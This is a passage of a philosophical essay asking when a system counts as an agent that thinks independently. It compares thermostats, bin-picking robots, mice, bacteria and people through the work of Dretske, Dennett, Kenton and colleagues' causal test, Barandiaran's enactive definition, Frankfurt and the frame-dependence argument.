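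In *Are Plants Cognitive*, Segundo Ortin and Calvo cite evidence of learning and memory in plants and argue that plants may literally be cognitive agents. If some plants learn in the way Dretske required, some of their behaviour would pass his test, despite what he said about the gilia.

Information may also matter to behaviour that an animal can't modify. *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* suggests testing this by changing the information that a sensory state conveys without changing what the state causes. Suppose a state normally occurs when prey is near and makes an animal strike. Researchers might arrange for the state to occur as often when prey is absent as when it is near. If the animal still strikes but catches less, its success depended on the information. Dretske could accept this and still deny that the information explains how this particular animal came to strike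 in that state.

### A duplicate with no history

Suppose that an exact replica of a living adult, which philosophers call swampman, forms in a swamp by pure chance. It has learned nothing, so what its states indicated in the past can't explain why they control its movements. By Dretske's definition, it has no reasons for anything it does, at least until it learns something. Butlin likewise accepts that swampman would not immediately be an agent.

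This is a serious drawback. If the replica misses the last train, it will look for a night bus just as the original person would, and working out another way home was supposed to be a clear case of independent thought. Butlin considers basing agency on present causes instead, such as reasoning in the moment. He objects that this would make it hard to distinguish AlexNet from the Atari program, since neither does much reasoning before it responds. That is a good reason to accept that past learning can make something an agent. But the replica does reason in the moment, and the objection doesn't show that such reasoning isn't enough for agency.

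Duplication is routine with machines. A company can train one robot and load its weights into a hundred others that have never attempted a lift. These copies differ somewhat from swampman, whose resemblance to anyone is an accident, because they push parts away from the wall as a result of pushing having earned rewards in training. But a different robot earned those rewards. Butlin's claims concern particular implementations of an algorithm, not the algorithm itself, so it matters whether each copy has the right history.

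Dretske's definition needs a rule for where a system's own history begins, and either choice about copied robots has an awkward result. If the first robot's training counts as part of the copies' history, it is hard to see why the experience of a wasp's ancestors shouldn't count as part of the wasp's. If it doesn't count, two robots with the same weights could do the same work side by side, and only one would be acting for reasons of its own.

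### What the bird learned about butterflies

Lockery and Stich ask whether simple conditioning is a good model for human belief, but first they check Dretske's account against what biologists knew about the nervous system. The sea slug *Aplysia* draws in its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. Experimenters paired activity in one of the siphon's sensory neurons with a shock to the tail. Afterwards that neuron produced a stronger withdrawal, while another whose activity they had not paired with the shock did not. Learning had strengthened the neuron's existing connection to the gill's motor neuron. Lockery and Stich think this fits Dretske's account well, since what the neuron indicated still explains why its connection grew stronger and the other one didn't.

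Their objection concerns what such a state represents. Monarch butterflies taste foul because they store a poison from the milkweed they eat. Viceroy butterflies look much the same but are harmless. A bird that has eaten a few monarchs avoids both kinds, and the state that makes it turn away indicates three things at once: foul-tasting monarchs, monarchs in general (including the occasional one that stored no poison), and monarchs and viceroys together.

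Dretske's rule is that a state represents whatever explains how it gained control of behavior, so the bird's state represents the foul-tasting monarchs. Lockery and Stich reply with the example of a rat that gets food for pressing a lever only when a light flashes, and not every time it does. By Dretske's rule, the rat's state would represent only the flashes that led to food. It seems much more natural to say that the rat has learned about the light, which also explains why it presses at every flash. But if a state represents everything that triggers it, the bird is never wrong about a viceroy. The same difficulty arose with Joan's fox.

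Dretske could answer that the rat presses at the other flashes by mistake, because it can't tell them from the rewarded ones. This allows for error, but it means the rat is wrong surprisingly often. The same question arises for the bin robot if glare sometimes triggers the state that normally accompanies a shiny part. Engineers will call the resulting reach a mistake because they want parts, but the account was supposed to work without appealing to anyone else's purposes.

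Human beliefs can also be more precise than conditioning seems to allow. Oedipus believed that Jocasta would be a good person to marry, but he did not believe this of his mother, although they were the same woman. An internal state that indicates Jocasta's presence also indicates his mother's. Lockery and Stich conclude that Dretske described only the crudest sort of belief, though they think his historical explanations are useful for understanding animals.

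### Whether human meaning is derived too

In an essay he first circulated in 1986, Dennett argued that the meaning of people's thoughts is no more definite than the meaning of a machine's states. He imagined a drinks machine that accepts American quarters and occasionally accepts a metal slug. Accepting the slug counts as a mistake only because the machine's owners want quarters.

Suppose a company then moves the machine to Panama, choosing it because it accepts quarter-balboas, which have the same size, weight and metal as American quarters. The internal state that used to mean "quarter" now means "quarter-balboa", and an American quarter now counts as a slug, though nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett thought that if the machine had instead arrived in Panama by accident, there would be no deeper fact about what its state meant on the first day.

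Searle and Dretske could accept this about drinks machines, whose meaning derives from people. They held that human thoughts have original meaning, which doesn't derive from anyone else's. Dennett replied with another thought experiment. Suppose you want to sleep until 2401, and you build a robot to protect you until then. It has to find energy, avoid danger, make plans and sometimes cooperate with other robots. Over the centuries it may take up projects you would never have approved. Anyone who thinks artefacts have only derived meaning has to say that all the robot's plans are about things only because you built it for a purpose.

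But people are in a similar position. Dennett borrowed Richard Dawkins's description of living things as survival machines for their genes. If the robot's meaning comes from the purpose you built it for, ours comes in the same way from natural selection. Natural selection has no foresight and represents nothing, so a source of meaning doesn't have to think.

Dretske responded that the robot's states would probably acquire meaning of their own as it learned. Dennett did not think learning could make such a difference. He agreed with the philosopher Jerry Fodor that any line between the period when a state is acquiring its meaning and the period when it can be wrong would be arbitrary. If a young bird pecks at a red bead while it is still learning about pellets, it may be making a mistake, or its internal state may not yet mean "pellet".

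Dennett added that if trial and error in one lifetime can give a state its meaning, trial and error over many generations should be able to do the same. A newly hatched cuckoo tries to roll the other eggs out of the nest. The chick does not know why it does this, but natural selection favoured the behaviour because it removes the chick's rivals.

This argument is persuasive against the claim that only learning can create meaning. The cuckoo chick and the pellet-eating bird still differ, because the bird's own experience explains what it does and the chick's doesn't. But the argument weakens a common objection to independent thought in machines. If natural selection could shape people without depriving them of thoughts of their own, the fact that engineers built a robot for a purpose isn't enough to show that it has none.

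## Whether a system would act differently if its actions had other effects

Dretske's definition depends on a system's past, which makes swampman and copied robots hard to classify. Another approach is to change the effects of a system's actions and see whether it then acts differently. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022; published in *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023) proposes that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world.

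Kenton and colleagues started from Dennett's idea that an agent acts for reasons. A firm sets a price because it expects that price to bring in the most profit. If it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, it would probably set a different one. Kenton and colleagues call this counterfactual adaptation, since it concerns what a system would do in circumstances that may never arise.

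### The mouse on the ice

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy. It goes where it chooses with a probability of 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and on the left with a probability of 0.1. A mouse that chooses right can get the cheese by going right when the cheese is there, or by slipping left when the cheese is on the left:

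P(cheese if it chooses right) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

P(cheese if it chooses left) = 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

The table repeats the calculation for other conditions.

| Chance of going where it chooses | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Choosing right succeeds | Choosing left succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% |
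| 0.25 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.60 | 0.9 | 58% | 42% |

If the cheese moves mostly to the left, as in the second row, a mouse that learns of the change should switch sides. In the last row, the ice is more slippery than before, but right is still the better choice, so even a perfectly rational mouse would still choose right. To test for adaptation, an experimenter has to make a change large enough to alter the best policy.

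Kenton and colleagues represent the example as a causal graph, with a node for each variable and an arrow for each direct influence. The mouse's choice affects its position, and its position affects whether it gets the cheese. They also add a "mechanism" node for each variable, which determines how that variable depends on the ones before it. The mechanism for the position is the chance of slipping, the mechanism for getting the cheese is where the cheese usually is, and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's policy. Salting the ice changes a mechanism, the chance of slipping, whereas picking the mouse up and putting it on the left changes its position once.

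To find out whether one mechanism influences another, an experimenter changes the first, holds everything else fixed and checks whether the second responds. If the mouse's policy changes when the cheese's usual place does, the experimenter draws an arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the policy. This arrow runs from a later event to an earlier choice, but the future doesn't have to affect the past, because the mouse can learn from previous trials.

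Two more experiments identify decisions and goals. If the experimenter hands out cheese at random, wherever the mouse ends up, the mouse has no reason to adjust to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. If the experimenter instead carries the mouse to a random square whatever it chooses, the mouse has no reason to care where the cheese usually is, which shows that it had been responding because its choice made a difference. Its choice therefore counts as a decision, and getting the cheese counts as its goal. Animal psychologists use a related method, outcome devaluation, in which they make a reward unattractive and see whether the animal still works for it.

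### Turning the heater into a cooler

Kenton and colleagues test a thermostat by changing the heater so that it cools the room. Suppose the set point is 20 °C and the room has dropped to 19 °C. The thermostat switches the heater on as usual, the room gets colder, and the thermostat keeps the heater running because its rule for switching hasn't changed. It passes the feedback test because it can cope with an open window, which only weakens the effect of heating, but it fails this test because it can't cope with a change that reverses the effect.

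If the designers had known that the thermostat would control a cooler, they would probably have reversed its wiring. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, although the thermostat alone is not.

Ashby's homeostat does better at adapting when its actions have different effects. Reversing one of its connections also reversed the effect of a current, and the machine recovered without its designer's help.

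A trained robot whose weights no longer change is more like the thermostat. Suppose a factory buys new bins with a lip, and any part the robot pushes away from the wall jams under the lip. A grasp after a push now succeeds only one time in twenty. The value of a push falls from 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 in the earlier calculation to 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, well below the 0.2 for grasping the part against the wall. The robot keeps pushing anyway. Repeating the same training with the new bins would produce a robot that grasps immediately. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the learned policy.

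The robot with fixed weights can still reach for a misplaced part because its existing policy covers that situation, but the lip requires a different policy.

### A robot that learns while it works

Some networks have fixed weights but receive a record of recent events as part of their input. Suppose the robot's input includes its last twenty attempts. After three pushes have jammed parts under the lip, the record leads the network to produce different movements, and the robot starts grasping parts against the wall without having been retrained.

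This case is harder because it is unclear whether the policy has changed. If the policy is the rule that turns the record and the camera image into a movement, it has not changed, because the weights fix that rule. If the policy is the rule that turns the camera image alone into a movement, it changed after the third jam.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. They point out that an observer can draw essentially the same causal model of a mouse with or without mechanism nodes, and that the procedure finds an agent only in the version that has them. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues more broadly that such verdicts depend on the choice of variables. Roman Leventov, in the LessWrong discussion *discovering agents*, adds that people can change their policy after a single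 event, so assuming that mechanisms stay fixed during one interaction is risky.

Kenton and colleagues suggest a way to draw the line when they discuss a program that repeatedly chooses between slot machines. They treat each play as one round and the policy as the rule the program uses in that round. Payouts from earlier rounds affect this rule, so the program passes, though Butlin's definition excludes such a program. Tom Everitt, a co-author, said in a comment on a forum post by zac_kenton (2022), also titled *Discovering Agents*, that they should perhaps have given this method more prominence.

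It seems better to treat each attempt to lift a part as one round, in which case the robot with the record passes too. The slot-machine program's code never changes either, and presumably neither do the biological rules by which a mouse learns. An observer who counted such fixed rules as the policy would have to say that the mouse never adapts. Turing made a similar distinction when he said that learning changes only a machine's lesser, temporary rules.

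If its training included bins with lips, the robot might still pass just by using the record to identify which of two familiar kinds of bin it is facing. A better experiment would change the effects of its movements in a way that its training never included.

### The rock in the pipe

Kenton and colleagues think their definition improves on judging a system only by what it actually does. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water as well as a plug made for the job, but the rock would be the same size if the pipe were wider. They argue that the method of Orseau and colleagues could wrongly count such an accidental fit as agency. That method also works poorly for very simple behaviour, such as choosing between left and right, because stating the system's goal is no shorter than stating its choice. An experimenter could still check whether the choice changes when its effects do.

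MacDermott and colleagues returned to prediction, but replaced the yes-or-no answer with a score for how much better a goal predicts behaviour than random guessing does. (MacDermott and Everitt worked on both papers.) In their example, the mouse can see where the cheese is. It scores 0.19 if it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time and 0.69 if it always does, which is the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because it is unlikely to fail so consistently by accident.

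The score's drawback is that it depends on the situations in which people observe the system, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that experiments like those of Kenton and colleagues might separate a system's real goals from ones that merely fit its behaviour. For example, in the old bins, the goals "lift parts" and "move parts away from the wall, then grasp" predict much the same movements. In the new bins, which have a lip, they predict different movements, and the robot with fixed weights moves as the second goal predicts.

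### How the system finds out

The test is unfair if the system has no way to learn of the change. If someone moves the cheese for a single trial, the mouse's failure to switch sides shows nothing. Kenton and colleagues therefore imagine a change that lasts through many trials, with the experimenter recording what the mouse does once its learning has settled. They note that this would strictly take an infinite number of trials. With people, describing the change to them is usually enough.

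Because of this requirement, someone can always excuse a system that fails by saying it wasn't properly informed. That excuse is weak for the thermostat, because its sensor registers the falling temperature while the machine is on, but it has no part that can use this evidence. A tenant with a thermometer and a switch would soon work out what was wrong.

A route planner is a more difficult case. If a bridge closes, the planner keeps sending drivers to it until someone updates the map, then immediately picks another route. Updating the map seems to inform the planner, whereas swapping the thermostat's wires seems to rebuild the thermostat, presumably because the map already represents the roads. But then we need to know what a system represents before we can say whether it has learned of a change, and the definition doesn't explain what representation is.

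Ryan Carey, who has worked with Everitt on causal models, raised a related problem in the comments on zac_kenton's post. He said an observer needs to know which influences on a policy count as representations of what the system's actions do. He asked how accurate an ant's belief about a coming battle would have to be to count, and doubted that such questions have objectively right answers. When another commenter asked how much computation the method would need, Everitt answered that he valued the work mainly for making concepts clearer. He later added that it was important for the experiments to be possible in principle, even if not in practice.

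### Who does the adapting

Many things pass the test if a system is counted together with the process that created it. If a plumber chose the rock to fit the pipe, the two pass together, because she would have chosen a larger rock for a wider pipe. The taught-path robot passes together with its operator for the same reason. Leventov objected that most readers think of agents as physical systems and would find it strange to count a system together with its creation process.

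Everitt accepted that the thermostat "inherits its agency from the humans that designed it". He said much the same of a spinal reflex, which would have been different if humans had evolved in a different world. He contrasted these with "proper agents", which are agents in themselves. Humans qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

Including the thermostat's creation process moves the agency to its designers, because they would notice that the heater had become a cooler and change the wiring. Training a robot is different, because the engineers could install the new bins without noticing the lip, run the same training and still get a robot that doesn't push. They chose the reward, but they didn't work out how to respond to the lip.

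Even so, this adaptation happens during training, not while the robot is working. To decide whether a particular machine thinks independently, it makes sense to test that machine as it is, which is what Everitt's idea of a proper agent requires. By that standard, a digger wasp's inherited method of stocking its nest counts only if the wasp itself can change the method when it stops working.

### Adapting and weighing alternatives

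A system can adapt without thinking, as the homeostat does by blind search. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts Kenton and colleagues' definition as an account of "functional" agency, which leaves conscious experience aside, but also requires that a system can represent how actions relate to outcomes. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind for modelling agents from the outside and leaving out the mechanism that starts an action. In the mouse's graph, for example, the policy node specifies which side the mouse chooses, but not what happens inside the mouse when it chooses.

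*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* sets a stricter standard. An agent must build a model of the world, use it to evaluate the likely consequences of alternative actions, and be able to reliably carry out the best one. In the paper's example, someone is deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus. The exercise is worth +5, getting wet is worth −10, and the chance of rain is 0.8. Walking is therefore worth −5 in the rain and +5 if it stays dry:

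0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3

The person should take the bus if its expected value is higher than −3. A thermostat doesn't compare options like this, but a robot taxi does if it works out the time, cost and comfort of several routes before choosing one.

A system could avoid the comparison by storing the best action for every situation in a table. According to the paper, the table would need an entry for every combination of weather, bus delays, timing and goals, and would be little help with a new kind of goal. The paper also cites a 2024 proof by Jonathan Richens and Everitt that a system able to adapt to a wide enough range of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment. So adapting to many different changes, rather than switching sides once, is evidence of a model.

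The mouse's table suggests an experiment. Suppose the mouse can see the state of the ice and smell where the cheese usually is. It has learned to go left when the ice reverses its choices and, on other occasions, to go left when the cheese is usually on the left. When both conditions hold at once for the first time, right is the better choice again. A mouse that has only linked each sign with going left will go left, but one that works out where its choice will take it will go right on the first attempt.

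A system might also weigh alternatives and still fail to adapt. The robot with fixed weights might compare pushing with grasping by using a model of the bin that it learned in training. After the factory installed the new bins, it would still use the old model and continue to push. It would fail Kenton and colleagues' test because its model was wrong. The homeostat passes the test without having a model that could be wrong.

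## Having goals of its own

Some biologists and philosophers hold that independence requires goals that arise from the system itself, because a machine could adapt to every change in its surroundings and still pursue only goals that somebody else picked. The mouse on the ice changes sides when the cheese moves, and a bin robot in training stops pushing parts when pushing is no longer rewarded. But the mouse eats the cheese, while the robot gets nothing from lifting parts, and the engineers decided what to reward.

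This view is central to the enactive approach in cognitive science, which starts from the fact that living things have to keep themselves alive. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that this need gives an organism its own standard of success, whereas people supply the standard for present AI systems. An image classifier such as AlexNet depends entirely on human labels for what counts as correct, and language models need outside signals to evaluate their output.

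Having needs may also affect how well a system learns. Any two things resemble each other in countless ways, and an animal's needs determine which resemblances matter to it. A red food pellet and a red bead look alike, for example, but a hungry bird needs to tell them apart because only the pellet is food.

### Three conditions for agency

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) gives the best-known definition of this kind. It criticises earlier definitions for relying on undefined terms. One textbook, for example, counts as an agent anything that people can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it, which leaves "perceiving" and "acting" to intuition. *Defining Agency* starts instead from a description it treats as uncontroversial, that an agent is a system doing something by itself according to goals or norms, and draws three conditions from it.

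Barandiaran and colleagues first require individuality, which means that an agent must mark itself off from its surroundings. If it needed an observer to do this, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end. Someone could call a table, pen, paper, computer and lamp a "workplace", but only their usefulness to the person who works there makes them one thing. Barandiaran and colleagues think people usually describe robots as agents for similarly weak reasons, because a frame holds the parts together and the whole does something an observer finds useful.

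An agent must also be the source of its activity. Supplying the energy can't be the test, because a gliding bird lets the wind carry it and steers with tiny movements. (The 1943 scheme of Rosenblueth and his co-authors had classed such a bird as passive.) Statistics don't settle the matter either, since someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in nearly the same way. The definition instead requires an agent to change, at certain times, the conditions under which it and its surroundings affect each other. Slightly simplified, the equations are:

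dS/dt = F(S, E)

dE/dt = G(S, E)

Δp = H(S)

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of its surroundings, and p is some condition of their interaction. The first two equations treat the agent and its surroundings alike, but in the third only the agent changes p. For example, the ground holds a diver up before the dive. The diver's muscles remove that condition, and gravity then pulls the diver down.

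The third condition is that the activity follows a norm of the system's own. A planet can't fail to obey the law of gravity, but an agent can fail at what it is doing. It isn't enough for an observer to judge the behaviour good or bad by the observer's own standards. Barandiaran and colleagues applied the three conditions to five cases:

| Case | An individual? | Source of the activity? | Norm of its own? | Agent? |
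|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | no | no | no | no |
| Cell during passive osmosis | yes | no | yes, if it benefits the cell | no |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | yes | yes | no | no |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | yes | no | yes | no |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Each verdict applies to a single interaction. The kitten is not an agent while its mother warms it, but it may become one a minute later when it crawls towards her.

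### A swimming bacterium

The bacterium *E. coli* swims by rotating thin filaments called flagella. When they turn one way, it swims fairly straight. When some of them turn the other way, it tumbles and sets off in a new direction. If the concentration of food has risen over the last few seconds, it tumbles less often, so runs towards food last longer than runs away from it. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that the bacterium registers only that something is getting stronger or weaker, and has no access to its own position.

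A bacterium uses feedback to find food, as a thermostat does to control temperature. But the food also supplies the energy and material from which the bacterium rebuilds its membrane, its enzymes and the flagella it swims with. The membrane keeps the enzymes together, and the enzymes drive the reactions that repair the membrane. A bacterium that finds no food eventually loses all of these, including its means of finding food.

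The full definition generalises from this arrangement. An agent is a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, so that any of them would run down on its own. The network must also change how it interacts with its surroundings in ways that help maintain some of those processes.

A candle flame meets the first part of this definition. Heat vaporises the wax, the vapour burns, and the burning produces more heat. But the flame does nothing to find more wax when the candle is nearly finished, so it fails the second part.

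The bacterium's norm comes from how it is organised. It ought to find food, in the sense that it will cease to exist if it doesn't. *A Matter of Time* similarly describes the most primitive goal as remaining viable, and warns against treating this as a conscious intention.

Such a norm also provides a standard of error that nobody chose, which the thermostat by the fire lacked. The biochemist Julius Adler reported in 1969 that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it can hardly use. Swimming towards one of these is a failure by the bacterium's own norm.

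The same finding causes a difficulty, however, because Barandiaran and colleagues say that the regulation must come from the system as a whole. In their view, a part that follows a fixed norm regardless of the system's state acts as an outside constraint on it. When a bacterium heads for a chemical it can't use, its sensing proteins look rather like such a part. The paper's table specifies swimming that depends on metabolism, and only experiments can establish how much bacterial swimming fits that description.

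### Thermostats, robots and a tortoise

A thermostat fails the individuality condition. If someone takes its metal strip off the wall and puts it in a drawer, the strip still bends with the temperature as before. The thermostat also lasts as long in a room at 15 °C as in one at 20 °C, so only the tenant is worse off when it fails to hold the set temperature.

The taught-path robot fails for the same reasons, and the learned-policy robot fails despite its training. Its motors and circuits stay the same whether it lifts every part or drops them all, unless its owner scraps it for performing badly. According to *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025), a system that gets its reward from an engineer can hardly have agency of its own, because its norms are "borrowed, not generated".

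Engineers sometimes add a reward for curiosity, for example by rewarding a robot when it meets something it predicted badly. The bin robot might then explore the corners of the bin even if it got no reward for lifting parts. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* argues that this only replaces one human-designed objective with another.

Grey Walter's tortoises are harder to exclude. A tortoise with a low battery could enter its lit hutch and recharge. Driving used current from the battery, and the battery regained its charge because the tortoise had driven to the hutch. Each process depended on and enabled another, and the tortoise changed its response to light in a way that kept them all going. Under a literal reading of the definition, it arguably had a goal of its own.

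Unlike a bacterium, the tortoise did not make or repair its own parts. When its battery ran flat, it sat intact on the floor until somebody recharged it, whereas a starved bacterium falls apart. But the definition doesn't strictly require metabolism. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that life is sufficient but not necessary for agency, and they allow the interdependent processes to be patterns of brain activity or social habits. Their definition therefore rules out the bin robot, but not every possible machine. A later paper, *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025), traces agency from self-maintaining protocells, which are simple precursors of living cells, to human autonomy.

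### Between mechanism and thought

The bacterium may not think about its goal, even if it has one of its own. In *Bacteria Cognition and Natural Agency*, Fulda (2013) identified two assumptions that lead people to credit bacteria with cognition, and called them Cartesian. One is that anything directed at a goal must represent the goal and the means of reaching it. The other is that a special causal organisation, such as a computational architecture, separates systems that do this from merely automatic ones.

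Fulda (2017), in *Natural Agency*, argues that this Cartesian view creates a false dilemma by requiring bacteria to be either automata or full-blown thinkers. He thinks they are too adaptive to be mere machines but lack thinkers' open-ended responsiveness to reasons. A person might learn that food is poisoned from a label, a friend's warning or somebody else's illness, and would avoid it in each case, whereas a bacterium can respond only to what its receptors detect.

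In Fulda's account, agency is the capacity to respond to affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for the opportunities for action that surroundings offer a creature. A small hole in a wall, for example, is an escape route for a mouse but not for a cat. On this view, agency comes in degrees, from bacteria to people, and its simplest forms involve no cognition.

If the contrast with machines rests on adaptiveness alone, it is the weaker half of this argument, since a robot with cameras and a learned policy can cope with a wider range of situations than some bacteria. A better reason to separate them is that the bacterium's opportunities are good or bad for the bacterium, which brings back the norm in *Defining Agency*. The other half of the argument matters more here because, if Fulda is right, a system can have goals of its own without having thoughts, so such goals aren't enough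 for independent thought.

*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* avoids a direct conflict by allowing that different fields may need different concepts of agency. Its own concept requires deliberation, which excludes cells as well as thermostats.

### Reflecting on one's own desires

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt set a stricter condition in a 1971 article on free will and what makes someone a person. He distinguished first-order desires, which are desires to do things, from second-order desires, which are about one's own desires. Someone might want a cigarette and also want not to want it. Frankfurt was most interested in second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act.

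Frankfurt compared two drug addicts. The unwilling addict craves the drug but also wants to stop, and he wants to act on the desire to stop. If he gives in to the craving, he takes the drug against his will. The other addict also craves the drug, but doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. Frankfurt called such a creature a wanton, and he counted young children and all non-human animals that have desires as wantons. A wanton can still reason well about how to get what it wants.

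Requiring second-order volitions for independent thought would exclude most animals, and probably all of them. It would also exclude a three-year-old who works out that she can reach the biscuits by pushing a chair to the counter. She has solved the problem herself, whether or not she approves of wanting biscuits. Frankfurt's condition suits questions about freedom and responsibility better than questions about thought.

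It is also less clear than it seems how a machine could have the second-order desires that Frankfurt requires. A heating controller might contain a second loop that lowers the set point whenever the fuel bill gets too high. This loop acts on the first loop's goal, but nobody would say that the controller disapproves of its desire for warmth. Frankfurt also needs the second-order desire to express what the person really cares about. A hypnotist could presumably implant desires of both orders, and critics have asked why the second-order desire should express what the person cares about any more than the first-order one does.

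### Whether the origin of a goal matters

People, like robots, don't choose their starting goals. Natural selection gave them hunger and a fear of heights, and parents and teachers gave them much of the rest. If a robot's goal isn't its own because an engineer supplied it, it is hard to see how a person's taste for sugar could be their own, since natural selection supplied that. Dennett used a similar argument about the meaning of human thoughts.

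*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* answers that people can't be carrying out evolution's goals, because evolution has no purposes. Its main argument is that tracing rewards back to evolution only moves the question back a level, since evolution needs organisms that already survive and reproduce. The lack of purposes distinguishes evolution from an engineer, but the same can't be said of upbringing, because parents often have definite purposes for their children.

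The argument from evolution and upbringing works against the simple claim that a goal belongs to whoever first supplied it. It works less well against *Defining Agency*, where the question is what keeps a norm in force now. Suppose chemists build a bacterium from scratch that feeds on oil, so that it can clean up oil spills. Once alive, it needs oil to survive, even if the chemists lose interest in spills. By the test in *Defining Agency*, finding oil is therefore the bacterium's own goal, whoever designed it. By contrast, nothing in a thermostat depends on the old setting after someone turns down the dial.

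Self-maintenance explains the goals of bacteria better than those of people. A hunger striker acts against the needs of their body, yet few people would say the goal is any less their own. Barandiaran and colleagues can reply that psychological and cultural ways of life also sustain themselves and have their own norms. But a smoking habit sustains itself too, and a smoker may feel that it isn't truly theirs. Frankfurt's account is more helpful here because it makes ownership depend on whether the person wants to be moved by the desire.

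Frankfurt also thought that a person's will could be free even if causes outside their control determined everything about it. A woman whose parents raised her to care about medicine may examine that aim as an adult and keep it. The aim seems to be hers, even though it came from her parents. The bin robot can't do anything similar, because it has no other aims to weigh against the reward for lifting parts.

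### Goals that someone else has authorised

Dias Ferreira (2026), in the September preprint *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, also denies that the origin of a goal matters, but for a different reason. He works at Wyrde AI, and his main subject is personal assistants that decide for themselves when to act for a user. In his scheme, an agent is delegated if somebody holds a mandate over it, meaning a revocable record of what it may do for them. Otherwise it is autonomous, whether it has held its goals since its creation or was given them by a person who gave up all authority over it.

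He counts a program that learns a game by playing against itself as autonomous, and a coding agent that completes a task for a developer as delegated. A driverless car is also delegated if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip. Owning a system or being able to switch it off doesn't amount to a mandate.

For Dias Ferreira, a system must first be an agent, which requires it to have lasting commitments, perceive its situation, weigh what matters in it, choose within limits, and revise its behaviour in response to feedback. He treats a thermostat's set point as a minimal mandate because someone sets it and can change it. But the thermostat applies a fixed threshold without weighing anything, so he calls it a delegated system rather than a delegated agent.

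His scheme is useful for deciding who is responsible for what a machine does, but it is a poor guide to independent thought, because a mandate can end without any change in the machine. If the developer revoked the mandate and left the coding agent running, the agent would count as autonomous even though it was carrying out the same steps for the same internal reasons. Nor does having a mandate rule out thinking, since a solicitor acts under a client's mandate and often has to think more than the client does.

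### Four choices an observer makes

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, David Abel and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, argue that a system is an agent only relative to a set of choices, which they call a reference frame. They use the conditions from *Defining Agency* but split the last one into having a goal and adapting to pursue it. They argue that judging each of the resulting four conditions requires a choice that the system itself doesn't determine.

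An observer first has to choose a boundary between the system and its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. For a learning program that contains a neural network, the boundary might enclose the whole network and its source of random numbers, or only the last few layers, with the earlier layers counting as part of the environment. This choice can change which policy is best for the program. A thermostat's boundary may include the furnace or leave it out.

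The source of an action also depends on how the observer describes the situation. When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, the movement seems to come from the ball and its operator, while a bird's wingbeat seems to come from the bird. Abel and colleagues base this point on the work of Kenton and colleagues, who accept that their causal method identifies an agent only relative to the variables in the model.

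Goals are the hardest part, because an observer can attribute one to anything that produces outputs. Abel and colleagues imagine a broken thermostat whose output always sets the room to 20°. An observer can say that its goal is to set the temperature to 20°, or even that a rock's goal is to convince everybody that it is a rock. Research on inferring rewards from behaviour has found the same problem. If every outcome earns a reward of zero, all actions are equally good, so a reward of zero is consistent with any behaviour. An observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple or useful descriptions, to pick out the meaningful goals.

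Finally, the observer has to choose which changes count as adaptation. Anyone who counts every change of output will say the bin robot with fixed weights adapts when it reaches for a misplaced part. Someone else may say it never adapts, because the same image always produces the same movement.

### Whether the choice of frame is arbitrary

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* calls these choices arbitrary, but showing that several frames are possible doesn't establish that they are equally good. A train's speed depends on whether one measures it from the platform or from another train. A passenger about to step off has a good reason to care about the speed relative to the platform, and physicists have exact rules for converting one speed into the other. Abel and colleagues don't offer comparable rules for agency. They present their argument as purely philosophical, leave a precise definition and a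 formal proof to later work, and say it is unclear which ways of choosing a frame are defensible.

Abel and colleagues' broken thermostat illustrates this. A working thermostat set to 20° may keep a room at the same temperature for months, so both devices seem to fit the same goal. But if a tenant turns the dial to 17°, only the working one responds. The broken thermostat's output never depends on anything that happens to it, so it shows no change in behaviour that any observer could count as adaptation. It therefore fails the fourth condition in every frame, unless the system is defined to include the engineer who comes to repair it. Their claim about adaptation covers only "many" systems, so this case doesn't refute it, but it does show that some judgements stay the same when the frame changes.

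A system that maintains itself may go further and supply the frame. Barandiaran and colleagues describe interdependence as an "objective criterion" for what belongs to a system. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* borrows their conditions but doesn't discuss this criterion. For the bacterium, it helps with all four choices:

| The observer's choice | What the bacterium's self-maintenance supplies |
|---|---|
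| Boundary | The processes that depend on one another and would run down alone |
| Source of action | The changes that this network makes to its interaction with its surroundings |
| Goal | The conditions it needs in order to continue |
| Relevant adaptation | Changes that help to maintain some of its processes |

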